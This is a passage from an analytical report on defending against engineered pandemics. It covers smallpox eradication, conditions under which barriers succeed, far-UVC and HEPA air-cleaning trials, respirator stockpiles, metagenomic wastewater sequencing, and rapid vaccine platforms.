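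The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in each affected country, but in crowded regions the virus kept spreading even at that level. Health workers then concentrated on finding cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them. This approach combined hardening, through vaccination, with detection and containment. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

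Smallpox was unusually suited to this approach. It infected only humans, so it could not return from an animal population. Nearly every patient developed a recognizable rash, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. Few other diseases have all of these features.

After the eradication campaign ended natural transmission of smallpox, the remaining danger was in laboratories. In 1978, virus from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected a medical photographer, who died. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks. Most countries stopped routine vaccination once the disease was gone, so most people now alive have never had the vaccine, which leaves the world more exposed to a deliberate release.

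### Conditions the successes share

In most of these cases, every attack had to pass through a narrow interface. All the water in a city came through a few pumping stations, blue boxes worked only through trunk lines, and a plane has one cockpit door. Chip cards did less to reduce total fraud because criminals could also use card numbers away from the shop counter. Smallpox had no such interface, since any contact between two people could spread it. That helps explain why the campaign needed so many health workers and had to search for individual cases.

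Hardening was also easier when one party could change the interface. A city owned its waterworks or could direct the company that did, and the Bell System could redesign most of a national telephone network. Millions of shops and banks used payment cards, but a few card networks set the rules for all of them. Nobody had full control at the bus station, where managers ran the phones but federal rules kept the access codes open.

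Someone also had to make the change compulsory or profitable. Regulators gave airlines a deadline, and card networks moved the cost of fraud to shops that delayed. The Bell System needed no outside order because it bore the losses from blue boxes and expected the change to make calls faster. Cities had strong evidence for water filters by 1893 but often had no deadline, and Chicago did not filter its water until 1947.

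The last condition is an adversary that cannot adapt to the defense. Typhoid bacteria have evolved resistance to several antibiotics, but not a way through a well-run water filter. Filtration also didn't drive them to new routes, since the typhoid that remained in milk and oysters had been there all along. Human opponents can learn from failed attempts or move to another target. The separate signaling channel and the payment chip both worked as their designers intended, but fraud continued elsewhere.

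Once released, an engineered pathogen spreads as blindly as cholera did in Hamburg, and a filter that removes natural viruses would remove it too. But its designer can plan around existing defenses, perhaps by choosing an agent that spreads through food or touch if most buildings have clean air. Past success against disease is therefore good evidence that a barrier can stop transmission by the route it covers, but weaker evidence that an attacker would use that route.

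### Failed barriers and survivable losses

A list of successes is weak evidence of how often hardening works, because it leaves out the barriers that failed. Some protected against the wrong thing. Cutler and Miller recount that cities wasted large sums on ventilation campaigns against foul air before doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Attackers got around other barriers, as the hustlers did at the bus station. Decades of spending on missile defense have not produced a reliable shield against a large attack.

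Between 1900 and 1940, 24 of the 25 cities in Anderson and colleagues' study set limits on bacteria in milk, and 22 required that milk come from cows tested for tuberculosis. Experts at the time considered these measures essential, but the study found no sign that either reduced deaths, possibly because cities enforced them poorly. Someone choosing examples from the same cities and decades could easily pick water filters and overlook the milk rules. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of barriers chosen before anyone knew how they would perform.

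Even the successes mostly came after repeated losses. Typhoid killed a reported 35,000 Americans in 1900 alone. Blue boxes cost telephone companies money for well over a decade before the first separate channel opened. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall only around 1970, after decades of growing along with traffic. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite computer worms as a threat that better software and faster patching brought under control, but they admit that for a time teenagers could knock major websites offline.

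These losses gave defenders the evidence and political support to act. Defenders could also see which barriers worked, because some cities and companies adopted them earlier than others. When cholera reached Hamburg in August 1892, the city was already building a filter plant. The epidemic killed more than 8,000 people, but the city survived and finished the plant in May 1893. If a harm is irrecoverable, the barrier has to be working before the first attack that could succeed.

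## Clean air and protective equipment against engineered pandemics

People with a respiratory virus breathe out particles that carry it. Someone standing close by can inhale them within seconds. Smaller particles may float for hours, so they build up in a closed room and can infect people on the far side. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light reduce this build-up for everyone in the room. A respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters each breath, mainly protects the wearer.

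*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) recommends preparing buildings before an attack. The most contagious diseases tend to be airborne, and people spend about 90 percent of their time indoors. An engineered pathogen might also spread before symptoms appear and evade existing vaccines. Continuous air cleaning protects people before anyone knows of an outbreak. But equipment that runs every day, nearly everywhere, has to be cheap, quiet and safe over many years, and keep working after people have lost interest in it.

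### Equivalent air changes

A room has one air change per hour when ventilation supplies it with a volume of clean air equal to the room's volume every hour. A filter or lamp provides one equivalent air change per hour (eACH) if it lowers the concentration of live pathogen as much as that ventilation would.

If the air is well mixed and an infected person keeps breathing out virus, the concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the number of air changes an hour. Raising that number from *a* to *a* + *x* therefore cuts the concentration to *a*/(*a* + *x*) of what it was. A classroom with 2 air changes an hour needs 6 more to cut the concentration to a quarter, and another 24 to cut it to a sixteenth.

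A fourfold cut in concentration can reduce infections by much less than fourfold. In the Wells-Riley model, which dates from work on measles, a person who inhales a dose d becomes infected with probability 1 − e^(−d). Cutting the dose from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the risk from 18 to 5 percent, but cutting it from 5 to 1.25 lowers it only from 99 to 71 percent. Air cleaning therefore gives the smallest proportional reduction in risk where people spend many hours in a room with someone very contagious.

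### Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light

Ventilation dilutes the virus with outdoor air. Lerner and colleagues cite eight hospitals where open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice the usual mechanical rate for high-risk wards. During a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, raising classroom ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes an hour cut infections among close contacts by 97 percent. But heating that much fresh air in a cold winter is expensive. People also disagree about whether to open windows, and many newer offices have no windows that open.

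A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter removes 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across, the hardest size to catch, from the air that passes through it. The main limit is usually how much air the fan can move. Lerner and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which one air change through a HEPA filter cleared 85 percent of coronavirus particles from the air, and seven cleared 99.97 percent.

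Ultraviolet light inactivates airborne microbes without removing the particles that carry them. Conventional germicidal lamps, at a wavelength of 254 nanometers, can burn skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or aim them at the air above people's heads. Far-UVC, at about 222 nanometers, barely penetrates living tissue, so it can shine throughout an occupied room. A newer option is to release triethylene glycol, a disinfecting vapor. Lerner and colleagues find the early evidence for far-UVC and the vapor strong, but they recommend upper-room lamps and portable air cleaners for now because questions remain about the newer methods' long-term safety and effectiveness.

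All of these methods are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they work without prior knowledge of which pathogen is present. A filter catches particles by size and motion, and fresh air dilutes every virus equally, so a mutation that helps a virus escape a vaccine does not make filtration or ventilation less effective. Ultraviolet light damages proteins and genetic material, which all viruses have, although some viruses need a larger dose than others. Lerner and colleagues add that a general defense does not reveal which threats a government fears most, as a stockpile of one particular vaccine might.

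### Far-UVC in test rooms

*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known test of far-UVC. The researchers continuously released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria into a sealed chamber at the University of Leeds, about the size of a small bedroom (32 cubic meters), while ventilation supplied 3 air changes an hour. They then switched on five ceiling lamps and measured how many live bacteria remained in the air.

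The result depended heavily on how bright the lamps were. International guidelines limit exposure at this wavelength to 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours, while an American professional body allows about twenty times as much on the skin. With the lamps near the American limit, live bacteria fell by 98.4 percent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour (eACH). Near the international limit, they fell by 92 percent, or 35 eACH. At a tenth of that brightness, they fell by 29 percent, little more than one eACH.

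Even 35 eACH is far more than a filter usually provides. Eadie and colleagues calculated that a portable air cleaner would add 6 to 15 eACH in the same chamber. In a 200-cubic-meter classroom, the same cleaner would add only 1 to 2.5 eACH.

Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, next tested far-UVC lamps in a room at Columbia University where staff empty dirty mouse cages. The bedding releases large amounts of a mouse norovirus that is harmless to humans, so the researchers did not have to add any microbes. They ran four lamps on alternate weeks for four months, and infectious virus in the air samples was 99.8 percent lower with the lamps on.

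On the usual assumption of perfect mixing, that would amount to 14,800 eACH. Buonanno and colleagues did not believe this figure, because much of the fresh air flowed out of the door without reaching the sampler. Allowing for poor mixing, they estimated 1,480 or 2,960 eACH, with a wide margin of error.

The lamps also worked better in both rooms than laboratory data predict. Based on the doses that kill the same bacteria in a benchtop device, the Leeds chamber would have needed an average light intensity of about 42 microwatts per square centimeter to reach 184 eACH, but the measured averages were between 2 and 3. Tumbling particles may receive light from more sides in a real room, but nobody has confirmed this. Without a confirmed explanation, it is hard to predict how well lamps will work elsewhere. Sensitivity also varies by virus, so a system meant for unknown pathogens needs a generous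 margin. In the benchtop tests, mouse norovirus needed about nine times the dose that killed the same share of influenza virus.

### Trials in care homes

Neither experiment counted infections in people. Most trials that have counted them took place in care homes, where infections are frequent and residents spend most of their time indoors.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian homes. Over 110 weeks, the researchers switched the devices on in one zone of each home and off in a matching zone, then swapped them. Residents had 227 infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The rate was 9 percent lower with the devices on, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 23 percent lower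 to 9 percent higher, so chance could explain the difference. An analysis of the trend over the whole period found 12 percent fewer infections a week, which was statistically significant, but it deserves less weight because the researchers added it after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial. In a commentary quoted by Facilities Dive, the Harvard researcher Michael Klompas concluded that air cleaning had so far shown only a limited effect on infections.

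A larger trial of HEPA filters found no clear benefit either. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 95 English homes to receive filters or carry on as usual, 91 of which completed it. The main analysis covered 1,158 residents, and those in the filter group had units in their bedrooms as well as in the communal rooms. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. After adjustment, the rate was 8 percent lower with filters, but the confidence interval ran from 36 percent lower to 33 percent higher.

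Air quality scientists objected that the filters were too weak. In CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech each estimated that the filters supplied one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. This criticism is convincing, because the bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and delivered 60 cubic meters an hour, or two air changes an hour in a room of 30 cubic meters. Allen and Marr also suspected that many filters were switched off. That is less certain, since staff recorded the typical bedroom filter as in use on 97 percent of days, though nobody visited to check or counted the hours. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted more filters, or the noise and cold drafts of stronger ones. If they are right, the trial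 is still a fair test of what portable filters achieve in such homes.

One striking result for far-UVC is hard to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve Danish care homes for six months. In a home with lamps in its common rooms, infections that needed hospital treatment were 88 percent lower than in ten homes without lamps. In another home, which had lamps in the bedrooms as well, they were only 31 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance, although more lamps should have worked at least as well. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and each type of installation was in a single home. The home with lamps only in its common rooms also cleaned those rooms every day, while the one with bedroom lamps cleaned its common rooms once a week. The count included urinary infections,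 which rarely spread through the air. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial.

A French trial described by Cornille, Luneau and colleagues (2026) in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* should provide better evidence about conventional ultraviolet light. Researchers installed 848 devices in twelve nursing homes and used hidden filters to block the light for one of two winters, so neither residents nor staff could tell when the devices were working. The second winter ended in April 2026. Like the Australian and English trials, this one has enough participants to detect a halving of infections but could easily miss a 20 percent reduction.

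### Trials in schools

Air cleaners reduce particles in classrooms, but their effect on illness is less certain. In *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality*, Lau, Bovaird and Nosham (2026) randomly assigned 317 Nebraska classrooms to air purifiers with filters or similar machines without filters. Absence due to illness fell in fall and spring but hardly at all in winter, and overall attendance did not improve. Each school had both kinds of classroom where possible, so children with filtered air could still catch infections from other classes at lunch or on the bus. The trial would therefore understate the benefit of putting filters throughout a school.

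Other school trials are small or incomplete:

- In Bradford, England, Noakes, Burridge and colleagues (2025), in *Class-ACT*, divided 30 schools into three groups. HEPA filters cut particles by 48 percent. The researchers dropped the ultraviolet group because there was no adequate guidance on using such devices in schools.
- An Italian trial found 12.5 percent less absence with air purifiers, according to Julin, Elgersma and colleagues (2026), in *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control*, but the result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In July 2026 they also reported that the Bradford findings on absence were still unpublished.
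- *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools* followed 38 students in two Swiss classes for seven weeks. Particles fell by 77 percent and absences for respiratory infections from 22 to 13. The estimated risk of infection fell by 27 percent, but with so few students the data were also compatible with a small increase.

Together, the trials suggest that ordinary installations prevent perhaps a tenth or a quarter of infections, far fewer than three in four. They do not test what would happen if nearly every building had strong air cleaning. Blueprint Biosecurity's research program includes a randomized trial in about 50 real-world settings. The nonprofit regards far-UVC as a near-term tool, according to Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025).

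### Skin, eyes and ozone

Far-UVC is safer than conventional ultraviolet light because the outer layers of skin and eye absorb it before it reaches the living cells beneath. Its safety depends on a filter in the lamp that removes longer wavelengths. Eadie and colleagues report that studies of filtered lamps in animals and people had found no long-term harm, but few people have spent years under them. The twentyfold gap between the American and international limits accounts for the difference between 184 eACH and 35 in the Leeds chamber.

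Far-UVC lamps also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs and can react with other chemicals indoors to form fine particles. Buonanno and colleagues found no increase in either, but their room had 36 air changes an hour, enough to carry ozone away before it could build up. For *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran their experiments in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour, which is much closer to a normal office. The lamps are most needed in poorly ventilated rooms, but those rooms also retain the most ozone. In the Danish care homes, the first measurements found ozone below the instrument's detection limit, and the researchers began a fuller study with residents present.

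HEPA filters don't raise these concerns. Their main drawbacks are noise and drafts, which led the English homes to run them slowly.

### Can stacked measures cut transmission 10 to 20 times?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin splits his estimated 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission into three factors: fourfold from cleaner air, threefold from instant testing and quarantine, and 1.5-fold from a general boost to the immune system in the airways. He does not derive these figures, which multiply to 18. Measles has a reproduction number of around 15 in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would lower it to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

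The calculation assumes that all transmission happens in treated air. If only a share s does, and transmission there falls fourfold, the air factor is 1/(1 − 0.75s). The table shows the resulting R for a disease as contagious as measles and for one with an initial R of 3, similar to early Covid.

| Share of transmission in treated air | Air factor | All three factors | R from 15, all measures | R from 3, all measures | R from 3, clean air only |
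|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 18.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

When half of transmission occurs in untreated air, the measles-like disease spreads even if people adopt everything Buterin proposes. About 93 percent of transmission would have to occur in treated air to bring R below 1. Even if stronger lamps stopped all transmission in the treated half, the air factor would rise only to 2 and R would still be about 1.7.

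Testing and immune boosting alone would reduce the less contagious disease's R to about 0.7, enough to stop it, but both may be unavailable in the first weeks of an attack with an unknown pathogen. Clean air would then have to stop the outbreak alone, and at a fourfold reduction it would succeed only if it covered about 89 percent of transmission. Lower coverage would still slow the outbreak, leaving more time to develop tests and vaccines.

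Buterin's fourfold cut for the treated rooms is physically modest, since adding 35 eACH of far-UVC to a classroom with 2 air changes per hour would cut the concentration of virus more than 18-fold. The evidence from actual use is less encouraging. A summary attached to *Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, an investigation by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal light reduces airborne spread by 30 to 75 percent. A fourfold cut is a 75 percent reduction, the top of that range. At the bottom, all three measures together would reduce transmission only 6.4-fold even with full coverage, and the measles-like disease would have an R of 2.3.

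Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't interfere with each other. Quarantine sends infected people home from offices and schools, where the air may be treated, to households where it probably isn't. As testing began to work, a smaller share of transmission would therefore happen in treated air.

### Homes, close contact and other routes

Homes are the hardest places to protect. Families share meals and bedrooms for many hours, often with little ventilation, and no employer or building manager is responsible for the equipment. Nobody knows how much transmission a program limited to public buildings would miss. Hay and colleagues know of no data on what share of transmission comes from touch, from particles at close range or from particles across a room, so the first column of the table is largely guesswork.

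Air cleaning is too slow to prevent much transmission between people in close contact. At 35 eACH, a live virus stays in the air for about 100 seconds on average, and even at 184 eACH it stays for about 20. Breath from someone a meter away arrives sooner. This may help explain the disappointing results in care homes, where staff wash, dress and feed residents at arm's length.

In the English trial, the filters made no clear difference to stomach infections, which spread mainly by touch and through food. An attacker who chose one of these routes would face older defenses, such as handwashing and food inspection.

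### What clean air would cost

Hay and colleagues found no clear benefit from the filter units installed in their trial. They priced each unit at £240, plus £27 a year for electricity and £62 for a replacement filter. Fifteen units in a care home would cost about £10,000 over five years, and equipping all 15,000 care homes in England would cost £154 million.

Strong air cleaning costs more. Giving a 200-cubic-meter classroom six extra air changes an hour takes 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour. At the quiet setting that the trial used in communal rooms, this would require eight units and cost about £1,100 a year. Faster settings require fewer units but make more noise. Units can also deliver less clean air than advertised. The published version of the Swiss study, also titled *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools*, reports that each unit delivered 420 cubic meters an hour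 instead of the 600 its manufacturer claimed.

Far-UVC is silent and provides more air changes per device, but covering a whole building still takes many lamps. The Danish home that had them in bedrooms as well as common rooms used 96 lamps for 89 residents. The Founders Pledge summary says prices are falling but remain high compared with conventional ultraviolet light. In a year without a pandemic, the benefit would be fewer colds and less flu, so the uncertain trial results matter to whoever has to pay for the lamps.

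### Respirators for essential workers

Respirators work in the two situations where room air cleaning is weakest, at close range and in buildings without air-cleaning equipment. An N95, the common disposable type in the United States, filters out at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch. Leaks around the edges matter more than the filter material, so American workplace regulators assume a well-fitted half-face respirator reduces the particles the wearer inhales only tenfold.

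That protection also depends on how consistently the respirator is worn. If a respirator reduces the virus a nurse inhales tenfold while it is on, wearing it for 95 percent of the exposure reduces the total about sevenfold. Wearing it for 80 percent, perhaps because of meals and breaks with colleagues, reduces the total only about 3.6-fold.

Few people would wear a respirator every day in case of an attack that might never come. Lerner and colleagues expect that if governments tried to require it, many people would refuse, and education and mental health would suffer. A more realistic plan is to store respirators for the people who keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies running, and have everyone else stay at home during an outbreak. This keeps the outbreak from causing a wider collapse, even if it does not stop the virus.

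Reusable respirators suit a pandemic stockpile better than disposable ones because their rubber facepieces last for years and users can replace the filters. Ten million workers using one disposable mask per shift would need 1.8 billion masks for 180 shifts. Giving each worker a reusable respirator instead would cost $400 million, assuming a price of $40 each, including spare filters. Buying them in advance also avoids depending on factories during the emergency. Blueprint Biosecurity concluded in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, that manufacturers could not supply enough high-quality respirators for a future pandemic.

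The equipment has to be stored locally because workers may need it within days, and they need to have practiced fitting it properly. Above all, someone has to notice the outbreak early enough to tell them to put it on.

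## Early detection and rapid vaccines

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients arrive with the same unusual symptoms. This works badly if infected people feel well for months, or if the illness first looks like a cold. By the time doctors noticed a cluster of patients, much of the population would already be infected. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early warning at the nonprofit SecureBio, calls this a "stealth" pandemic. SecureBio looks for the pathogen's genetic material instead of waiting for people to fall ill.

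### How sequencing reveals an unknown pathogen

Most disease monitoring relies on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough of it to detect. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares PCR to searching a document for a particular word. PCR is cheap, fast and very sensitive, but someone has to know in advance which sequence to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then identifies which organisms they came from. SecureBio concentrates on sewage and nasal swabs, while the research project Lungfish (2026) also sequences air.

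The easiest check compares each fragment, or read, with the genomes of known viruses, but it misses new ones. To catch engineered viruses, Kaufman's team looks for junctions, the points where a known virus's original genome meets foreign code. Modifying a virus often leaves a junction, and a read that crosses it matches the virus at only one end. In computer simulations, the team's software flagged 71 percent as many reads as an ideal detector would. When the team added virus particles with engineered genomes to real sewage, the figure was 79 to 89 percent.

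The software has also found engineered sequences that nobody planted. One was an HIV-derived tool that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Another was a modified cytomegalovirus, which SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* traces to vaccine development at one of the monitored sites. Both were benign, but analysts had to investigate to establish that. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases and have reduced human reviewers' workload by about 80 percent, according to SecureBio (2026).

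Most reads from an engineered virus do not cross a junction, so this method uses only a small part of the data. Looking for known sequences that become more common each week uses more of it. Kaufman also wants to look for any sequence, known or unknown, that is becoming more common. He considers this the hardest signal for an attacker to avoid, because a pandemic pathogen has to spread, but detecting it takes more data than his team had collected. Flagging a sequence only because it does not belong in the sample is still a research problem.

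### What determines sensitivity

If a fraction *a* of sequencing reads comes from the pathogen, analysts who want to see *k* of its reads before raising an alarm need about *k*/*a* reads in total. Kaufman estimates that if 1 percent of a city's residents caught Covid in the past week, about one read in ten million from its wastewater comes from the virus. Collecting 100 such reads takes a billion reads, or about $900 of sequencing at list price. If a tenth as many people are infected, it takes ten times as much sequencing. At the same level of infection, influenza is 10 to 100 times rarer in wastewater than Covid.

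Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined sequencing data with local infection rates to estimate the cost of monitoring one site for a year. They assumed an alarm after 100 reads. The ranges show how much the answer depends on which wastewater study supplies the data:

| Pathogen and method | Alarm before 1% have been infected | Alarm before 0.01% have been infected |
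|---|---|---|
| Similar to norovirus, untargeted | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Similar to Covid, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Similar to Covid, hybrid capture | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Hybrid capture uses molecular probes to pull the genetic material of listed viruses out of a sample before sequencing. It makes very early detection affordable, but only for viruses that resemble something on the list. For an unknown respiratory virus, the middle row is a better guide. The wide range probably reflects differences between sewers, such as how much stormwater they carry, and between laboratory methods. Better sample preparation might therefore save as much money as cheaper sequencing.

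Samples taken closer to people contain less material from other sources. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compared waste from planes at Boston's airport with the city's sewage. Human viruses typically made up 13 times as large a share of sequencing reads in the airplane waste, mainly because it contained fewer bacteria that live in sewers. With one person in 1,000 infected, finding Covid would take about $75 of sequencing in airplane waste, compared with $1,000 in sewage. However, the comparison covers only four days at one airport, and airplane samples may miss rare infections because fewer people contribute to each one.

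Kaufman estimates that if 1 percent of people were infected in the past week, one read in 5,000 from a pool of 200 nasal swabs would come from the Covid virus, 2,000 times the share in wastewater. Sequencing swabs therefore costs little, but it is hard to find enough people to swab. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a pool of 200 swabs has only an 18 percent chance of including an infected person. SecureBio's staff collect about 30 swabs an hour in busy public places and had gathered more than 16,000 by March 2026.

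Delay also reduces sensitivity in practice. SecureBio's fastest result from wastewater took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying local health officials. Infections that double every three days grow fivefold in that time, so an alarm based on a sample taken when 0.1 percent of people were infected would arrive when 0.5 percent were. SecureBio thinks it could cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment.

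### Detection systems and their budgets

SecureBio and its academic partners run a wastewater network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites in two years. By March 2026, CASPER had detected measles 21 times, including a single case in an area with over a million residents. SecureBio points out that judging the network's sensitivity would also require counting the cases it missed.

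Kaufman thinks about $10 million a year could pay for a system that detects a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has been infected, though he stresses the uncertainty. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a larger federal program costing up to $100 million a year. It would include $44 million for swabbing travelers at 20 airports, which would detect a pathogen before 0.015 percent of air travelers were infected. Another $10 million would go to testing airplane wastewater at six airports, which would detect a pathogen before 0.04 percent were infected. Swab results would be ready within a day and wastewater results within two. Both infection thresholds come from simulations and describe travelers, who are not a random sample of the population.

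US federal funding for genomic surveillance is falling. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero et al., 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on it from 2020 to 2025, most of it emergency money. That supported 1,500 sampling sites covering 45 percent of the population. The budget fell to $155 million in 2026, and the White House requested $70 million for 2027. Most existing programs use PCR to look for expected diseases such as measles and influenza, so even the larger budget bought little protection against an unknown pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) recommends a trust fund that would provide several years of money at a time and automatically release more in an emergency.

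Someone also has to act on an alarm, and a week spent arguing over it delays the response as much as a week of laboratory work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a sequencing system that flags a possible new threat within 24 hours. Officials must then decide whether it is a contaminant or the next pandemic, who has the authority to respond and what to tell the public. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programs do not routinely share their data with the nearest city.

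### Vaccine platforms and the 100 Days Mission

A vaccine platform is a production method that stays largely the same from one disease to the next. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a piece of the virus inside tiny droplets of fat. The recipient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Developers can start as soon as someone publishes the virus's genome, without handling the virus itself. Other platforms use a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, or grow the viral protein in cell cultures, which usually takes longer to set up.

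Covid showed which steps take the time:

| Step | Days after publication of the genome |
|---|---|
| Moderna settles on its vaccine design | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin their large efficacy trials | 198 |
| Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | 303 |
| Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |

Designing the vaccine took two days. Testing took most of the remaining time, because an efficacy trial cannot finish until enough participants catch the disease. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people and based its final result on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Production then took longer than the trials. A year after the British authorization, less than half of the world's population was fully vaccinated, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose.

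The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, proposed the 100 Days Mission in 2021, and the G7 endorsed it that year. The aim is to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. CEPI wants to do much of the work beforehand by testing prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, preparing trial sites and agreeing with regulators on what evidence they will accept. Similar preparation helped Rwanda in 2024, when it began giving health workers an experimental Marburg vaccine nine days after declaring an outbreak, using doses that an American nonprofit already had in storage.

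Preparation cannot remove every delay. The immune system needs a week or more to respond to a dose, and rare side effects appear only after many thousands of people have had the vaccine. Regulators who authorized a vaccine at day 100 would have to rely heavily on blood tests and experience with similar vaccines. That might be a reasonable gamble in a severe pandemic, but a worse one if the pathogen is unlike anything in the prototype library. Some pathogens may also take far longer to develop a vaccine against, as with HIV, which still has none after four decades of research.

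The United States has cut back on mRNA, the fastest vaccine platform. In May 2025 the health department canceled awards to Moderna, worth up to $766 million, for mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. In August it announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory viruses because the viruses mutate. Within months, the Covid vaccines did lose much of their power to prevent infection, but they continued to prevent severe illness, and manufacturers can update an mRNA vaccine faster than most others. Before the August announcement, the department had put $500 million into a platform based on whole inactivated viruses.

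Other funders have replaced only part of this money. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million toward a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Red Queen Bio, a startup that designs treatments against engineered pathogens, raised $15 million.

### The race against doubling

A 100-day vaccine is worth far more against a disease that spreads slowly. The table assumes 1,000 infections when the 100 days begin:

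| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Infections after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33 | Nearly everyone |
| 5 days | 20 | About 1 billion |
| 10 days | 10 | About 1 million |
| 20 days | 5 | About 32,000 |

If infections doubled every three days, a single infection would grow to more than the world's population in 100 days. A real outbreak would slow earlier as it ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still come too late for most people. A three-day doubling time is realistic, since Covid spread at about that rate in many cities in March 2020. If infections doubled every ten days, they would grow about a thousandfold in 100 days. If producing and delivering the doses took another 100 days, infections could grow another thousandfold, from a million to a billion, so people would have to keep slowing the disease after the vaccine was first authorized.

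Barriers too weak to stop an outbreak can still slow it enough that most of the world is uninfected when the first vaccine is ready. If each infected person infects others about five days later, a three-day doubling time corresponds to a reproduction number of about 3.2. Cutting transmission 2.3-fold lowers that number to 1.4, and infections then double about every ten and a half days. Cleaning the air would cut transmission this much if three-quarters of it happened in treated rooms and fell fourfold there.

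A faster vaccine also reduces the number of times an outbreak can double before the vaccine is ready. Buterin's goal is to produce vaccines within a month. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every three days would double ten times, as many as one that doubles every ten days would during the wait for a 100-day vaccine.

Earlier detection gains less time against a fast-spreading disease. Kaufman estimates that detecting a pathogen at one infection in 1,000 people instead of one in 100 takes ten times as much sequencing or swabbing. That tenfold improvement catches the outbreak 3.3 doublings earlier, which is ten days if infections double every three days, or ten months for a stealth pathogen that doubles every three months. The main reason to build expensive sequencing networks is therefore to catch slow, hidden outbreaks, because doctors would notice a fast and severe one without them.

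### Attackers who design around the defense

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose MIT lab started the project that became SecureBio's detection team, doubts that medicine can protect people from engineered pandemics. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026), he calls vaccines the best defense against infectious disease, but he expects medicines that work against natural diseases to "fail miserably" once a skilled attacker can study them and plan accordingly.

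A vaccine or drug works by acting on particular features of a pathogen. In natural viruses these features change by chance, and scientists can often keep up, as they do with the yearly flu vaccine. An attacker, however, can find out which vaccines and drugs exist before choosing or altering a pathogen. A stockpile's good record against natural disease is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in an attack.

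Esvelt's main historical example is the Soviet Union, which weaponized smallpox and, according to defectors, tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in the city of Aralsk followed a weapons test on a nearby island. Quarantine and emergency vaccination ended it, so even a large weapons program did not necessarily produce a strain that defeated the existing vaccine. This is only mildly reassuring, because Soviet scientists had none of today's design tools.

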